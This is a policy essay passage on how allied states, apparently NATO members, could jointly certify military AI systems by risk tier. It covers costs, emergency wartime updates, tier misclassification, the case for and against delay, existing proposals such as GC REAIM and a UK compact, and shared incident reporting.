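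Systems that select targets would need joint testing or inspection, because an error can kill people before anyone notices it. Checking only a sample would probably miss a single faulty system, so staff from several allies would test every system before coalition forces used it. Joint tests are preferable where possible, since a country can show how its system performs without opening the design records. Inspectors would be more useful for systems already in service or for conditions that a test range cannot reproduce. Some allies' existing test agreements could cover part of this work.

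State A could still use a system in its own forces without the joint certificate, which would determine whether allies accepted the system in a shared operation. Each state would remain responsible for its own legal review.

The cost appears manageable. Suppose NATO's members certify 300 AI systems a year, of which 200 are logistics and office tools, 80 support decisions and 20 select targets. Partners retest 12 of the 80, using four people for two weeks each time. Each of the 20 joint tests takes six people four weeks. Allies also audit all 32 certifying bodies every four years, or eight a year, with five people for two weeks. The annual work is

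(12 × 8) + (20 × 24) + (8 × 10) = 656 person-weeks

or about 17 specialists working 40 weeks a year. Ten inspections a year in every ally would need 64. These figures are illustrative, and the joint tests account for most of the work, so the total depends mainly on how many systems select targets.

### The drone module in peacetime and war

The tier and any limit on recognition should depend on how the system is used. A could self-certify the module for counting lorries at A's own depots. Once B uses the module to warn C's commander about vehicles near a convoy, it becomes decision support. If B's artillery fires at vehicles the module picks out, the module needs a joint test, even if an officer formally approves each shot.

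Now suppose a war begins and the enemy covers its vehicles with a new kind of netting. The certified version missed 5% of vehicles but now misses 30%. A retrains the module in two days. Waiting for the normal tests would leave B's troops with a version that everyone knows is failing, so allies would need emergency rules that they had agreed on beforehand:

| Use of the module | Normal update | Urgent update in wartime |
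|---|---|---|
| Counting lorries at A's depots | A tests and releases it | A releases it the same day and tests it afterwards |
| Warning C's commander about vehicles near a convoy | A repeats the certified tests, and partners may retest | A tests it overnight on a shared image set. B may use it for 14 days, with "provisional" on the video |
| Picking out vehicles for attack | A joint team tests it before release | A joint team tests it for up to 72 hours. B may use it for 14 days if an operator confirms each target from another source |

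The extra confirmation matters because checking B's limit on mislabelled ambulances takes about 3,000 independent trials, and a short test is unlikely to include that many.

Allies should also limit consecutive emergency releases, perhaps to two, so that the exception does not become a loophole like Russia's snap exercises. The rules would work only if the allies had already collected the shared images, cleared the testers and decided who could sign the release, because they could not do all of that in 72 hours.

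### Would states put systems in the wrong tier?

A would have reason to describe a targeting system as decision support, because it could then avoid a joint test. The boundary is often unclear. Software that ranks 50 possible targets leaves the decision to an officer, but an officer who has only a few seconds for each target may accept the ranking.

Allies could reduce this risk by defining the top tier by effect, so that any software that puts forward a particular person or object for attack counts as selecting targets. The state that uses the system should declare the system's tier, since A may not know what B does with the module. Any ally that relies on the output could demand the stricter check for its own operations. Peer auditors could compare a sample of declarations with mission logs. If the logs showed that strikes regularly followed the module's labels within minutes, "decision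 support" would be the wrong description.

Some systems would still be misclassified, particularly where the logs are secret. But a single set of rules for all systems would either be so strict that it overwhelmed the testers with office software or so lenient that it let targeting systems through with little examination. Allies could also put a modest number of doubtful systems in the higher tier without many more staff. Moving up eight of the 80 decision-support systems would require about five more specialists.

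### Does delay cost lives?

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy argues that moving too slowly is the greater danger. By contrast, the experts whose model practices CNAS summarises recommend that governments follow the precautionary principle until states have more experience with military AI. The principle calls for caution, pause and review when the effects of a new product are unknown or disputed.

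The netting example shows why neither position suits every use. Suppose B's drones see four hostile vehicles and 100 civilian ones a day. The retrained module again misses only 5% of hostile vehicles, but it mislabels 3% of civilian vehicles as military, up from 1%. If normal testing takes six weeks, the drones will see 168 hostile vehicles and 4,200 civilian ones in that time. The old version would miss about 50 of the hostile vehicles and the new one about 8, so waiting would mean missing about 42 more, some of which might attack B's troops. But the new version would also mislabel about 84 more civilian vehicles as military.

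For convoy warnings, a false identification may cause only a detour, so B should probably accept the new version early. For targeting, any of the 84 could lead to an attack on civilians, so a three-day delay is much easier to justify. A should report both error rates before release, because an ally told only about the improvement in missed vehicles could not judge whether to accept the new version early.

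Delay is hardest to justify when the old system has no safe substitute. An air defence crew facing a new type of missile may have to use an untested update immediately or lose its base. The emergency rules should let the commander use the update, but require a record of the decision and a test as soon as possible afterwards.

### Who has proposed outside checks?

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) comes closest to proposing a peer audit. It recommends a "Military Readiness Assessment Methodology", in which states would assess themselves and then review one another. An expert network would help introduce it. The commission wants states to use the results to measure their progress and decide where they need help. It does not specify how often states should be reviewed, what reviewers could see or what would happen after a bad result.

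The commission also wants checks after significant updates, and audit trails that record training data, software changes and human interventions. These would give peer reviewers something to examine. According to the text on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, governments at the A Coruña summit took note of the commission's report, including its risk-based approach. This does not commit them to carrying out the recommendations.

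The model practices in the CNAS summary apply mainly to national testers. The experts also suggest that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations, and that governments consider what role the UN should have. They do not name an outside body to verify anyone's tests.

The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI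 serves good purposes.

The announcement does not mention military systems or name a body that must carry out the independent checks. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, so this could change. The Compact could still help defence ministries indirectly, because they buy general-purpose models from some of the same developers. An independent assessment of a model would give them a starting point for testing a planning assistant built on it.

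None of the three proposals requires an outside body to verify a state's military AI certificates. GC REAIM asks states to monitor their own compliance, the model practices are guidance for national testers, and the British plan concerns developers. NATO members that wanted a tiered design would have to assign the job of verification themselves and provide the staff and access to carry it out.

### Shared incident reports

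Reports from users can reveal errors that testers missed, whichever arrangement produced the certificate. GC REAIM recommends an international repository of military AI incidents with common categories, and secure channels for operators to report misuse or malfunctions.

It also proposes a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement, citing the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. That agreement shows that even rivals can accept narrow rules to prevent accidents. Allies checking certificates would need more detailed information, because they would be looking for faults in particular systems.

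Pooling reports can reveal a problem that a single ally would probably miss. Suppose a module's error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 after an update. An ally that checks 500 labels a month would expect 0.5 errors before the update and 1.5 after it. If it investigated whenever it saw three or more errors, it would have about a 19% chance of noticing the increase in a given month. Ten such allies together would check 5,000 labels and expect five errors before the update and 15 after it. If they investigated at ten or more errors, they would have about a 93% chance of noticing, with about a 3% chance of a false alarm in a normal month. This assumes that errors are independent and that all ten allies use the same version in similar conditions.

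For the figures to be comparable, each report would need:

- the software version, identified by its hash, and the tier the user had declared
- the sensor, terrain, weather and task
- what the system reported, what was actually there and how the user found out
- whether the operator caught the error, and any harm that followed
- the number of outputs the user checked in that period, including the correct ones
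- any immediate restriction on use, and whether other allies should adopt it

Error reports need to include the number of outputs checked, which is easy to forget, because 12 errors in 200 labels would be alarming and 12 in 20,000 might not be. The system should also include near misses, which reveal the same faults without the casualties. Users could omit the exact place, time and unit from their reports.

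States may hide incidents to protect their reputations or their exports, and an honest ally could look worse than a secretive one. Requiring states to file a return every month, even when they have nothing to report, would make silence easier to notice. Allies could also agree to count concealed incidents, but not promptly reported ones, against a state in its next peer audit. C's commander should be able to report errors directly, because C sees the labels but has no control over the module and less reason to protect it.

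Many errors will still go unreported. If the module fails to label a hidden vehicle and the convoy passes safely, nobody may ever know. A low number of reported incidents should therefore never be enough to extend a certificate, although a cluster of serious ones should be enough to suspend it.
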